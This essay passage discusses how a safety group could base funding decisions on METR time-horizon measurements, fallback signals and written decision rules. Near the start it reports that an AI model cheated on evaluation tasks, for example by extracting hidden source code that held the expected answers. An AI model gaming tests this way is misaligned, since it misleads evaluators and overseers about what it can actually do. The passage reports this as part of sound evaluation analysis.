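METR's time horizon, usually quoted at a 50 percent success rate, is an obvious candidate for this signal. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

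| Treatment of the cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Result for a 48-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Carry on as before |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Change course |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The group is already too late |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. As a fallback, METR judged the model by other benchmark scores from OpenAI and by the long-term trend, and concluded that it was not significantly beyond the best existing systems.

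The measure was also unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks used, according to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Both the group's trigger and its limit are far above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded set of tasks, introduced only in January, nearly saturated, meaning that it contained too few tasks hard enough for the best models.

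A revision could also move a model back below the trigger after it had fired. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would take a model measured at 55 hours down to 44, below the trigger. METR also doesn't measure every model, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In its last update to the tracker's log, in May, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure.

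Even an accurate figure in hours doesn't measure difficulty consistently. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The lead-time calculation is therefore more reliable for long tasks than for short ones, if the pattern continues beyond the tasks he studied.

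METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI systems kept improving quickly where a computer could check the answer but were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR also asked the systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

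That last result matters to a safety group because much of its work is designing tests and judging arguments. Agents' time horizon on software tasks could pass the trigger while they remained poor at the research the group wants to buy. The longer tasks may make a 48-hour trigger measurable, but the group would have to reconsider what a given number of hours means.

### What to write into a trigger

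A trigger tied to such a measure needs a fallback signal, a date and a named person who decides. It should also state which version of the measure counts, how to treat cheating, and whether to use the central estimate or one end of the interval.

The fallback should come from a different source and have its own threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. But success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of code.

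Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, these agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores implied task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's figure for OpenAI includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but a gap that large would remain under most adjustments. A group that applied its 48-hour threshold to data of this kind would wait far too long. Naam also reports an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's internal index, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. By that estimate, the group's threshold would nearly be met.

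Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI suggested tracking it in its base models to help pace AI development. Perplexity may show the speed of progress, but it would not directly show whether agents can do a safety group's research.

Signals from AI companies also depend on the companies' permission. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary of those tests. Anthropic later redacted evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies decide what access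 evaluators like METR get. The group's own trial is small and noisy, but it is the best fallback because nobody else can withhold it.

The group can also combine two signals. If each is right four times in five and their errors are independent, agreement should make the group 94 percent confident. If they conflict, they cancel out, and the best early share in the invented model returns to 0.25. Benchmarks that share tasks or methods will tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

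The date is there in case the signal never arrives, because a group waiting for a clear measurement could otherwise wait until it was too late to act. A second, later date helps if AI takes longer than the group expects. For example, a group that spends its reserve because it expects AI in 2027 should know how it will pay its staff in 2029, which is the kind of fallback thezvi asks for.

A named person has to decide because the evidence will probably be ambiguous. With the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a committee could have justified any decision, and staff whose projects were at risk would have had a reason to prefer the lowest figure. The group could write its trigger as follows:

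- **Signal:** METR's 50 percent time horizon for any public model passes 48 hours, on the tasks introduced in November 2026 and with cheating counted as failure.
- **Fallback:** If METR has published no such figure by 1 June 2027 for a model released in the previous four months, the group uses its own trial and the threshold of twice as much sound research per dollar.
- **Decision:** The research director decides by 15 June 2027 whether to move half of the reserve to AI-run research, and gives the board the reasons in writing.

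The choice between the central estimate and one end of the interval depends on which mistake is worse. In the invented model, a funder who spends 0.65 of the budget now after a false report that p is 0.8 loses 0.40 compared with the best schedule. A funder who spends only 0.07 after a false report that p is 0.2 loses 0.35. The two losses are close, so the central estimate is a reasonable choice. A group that could not rebuild its reserve after a false alarm should wait for stronger evidence before spending all of it. It could release a quarter when the central estimate passes the trigger and the rest when the lower end of the interval does too.
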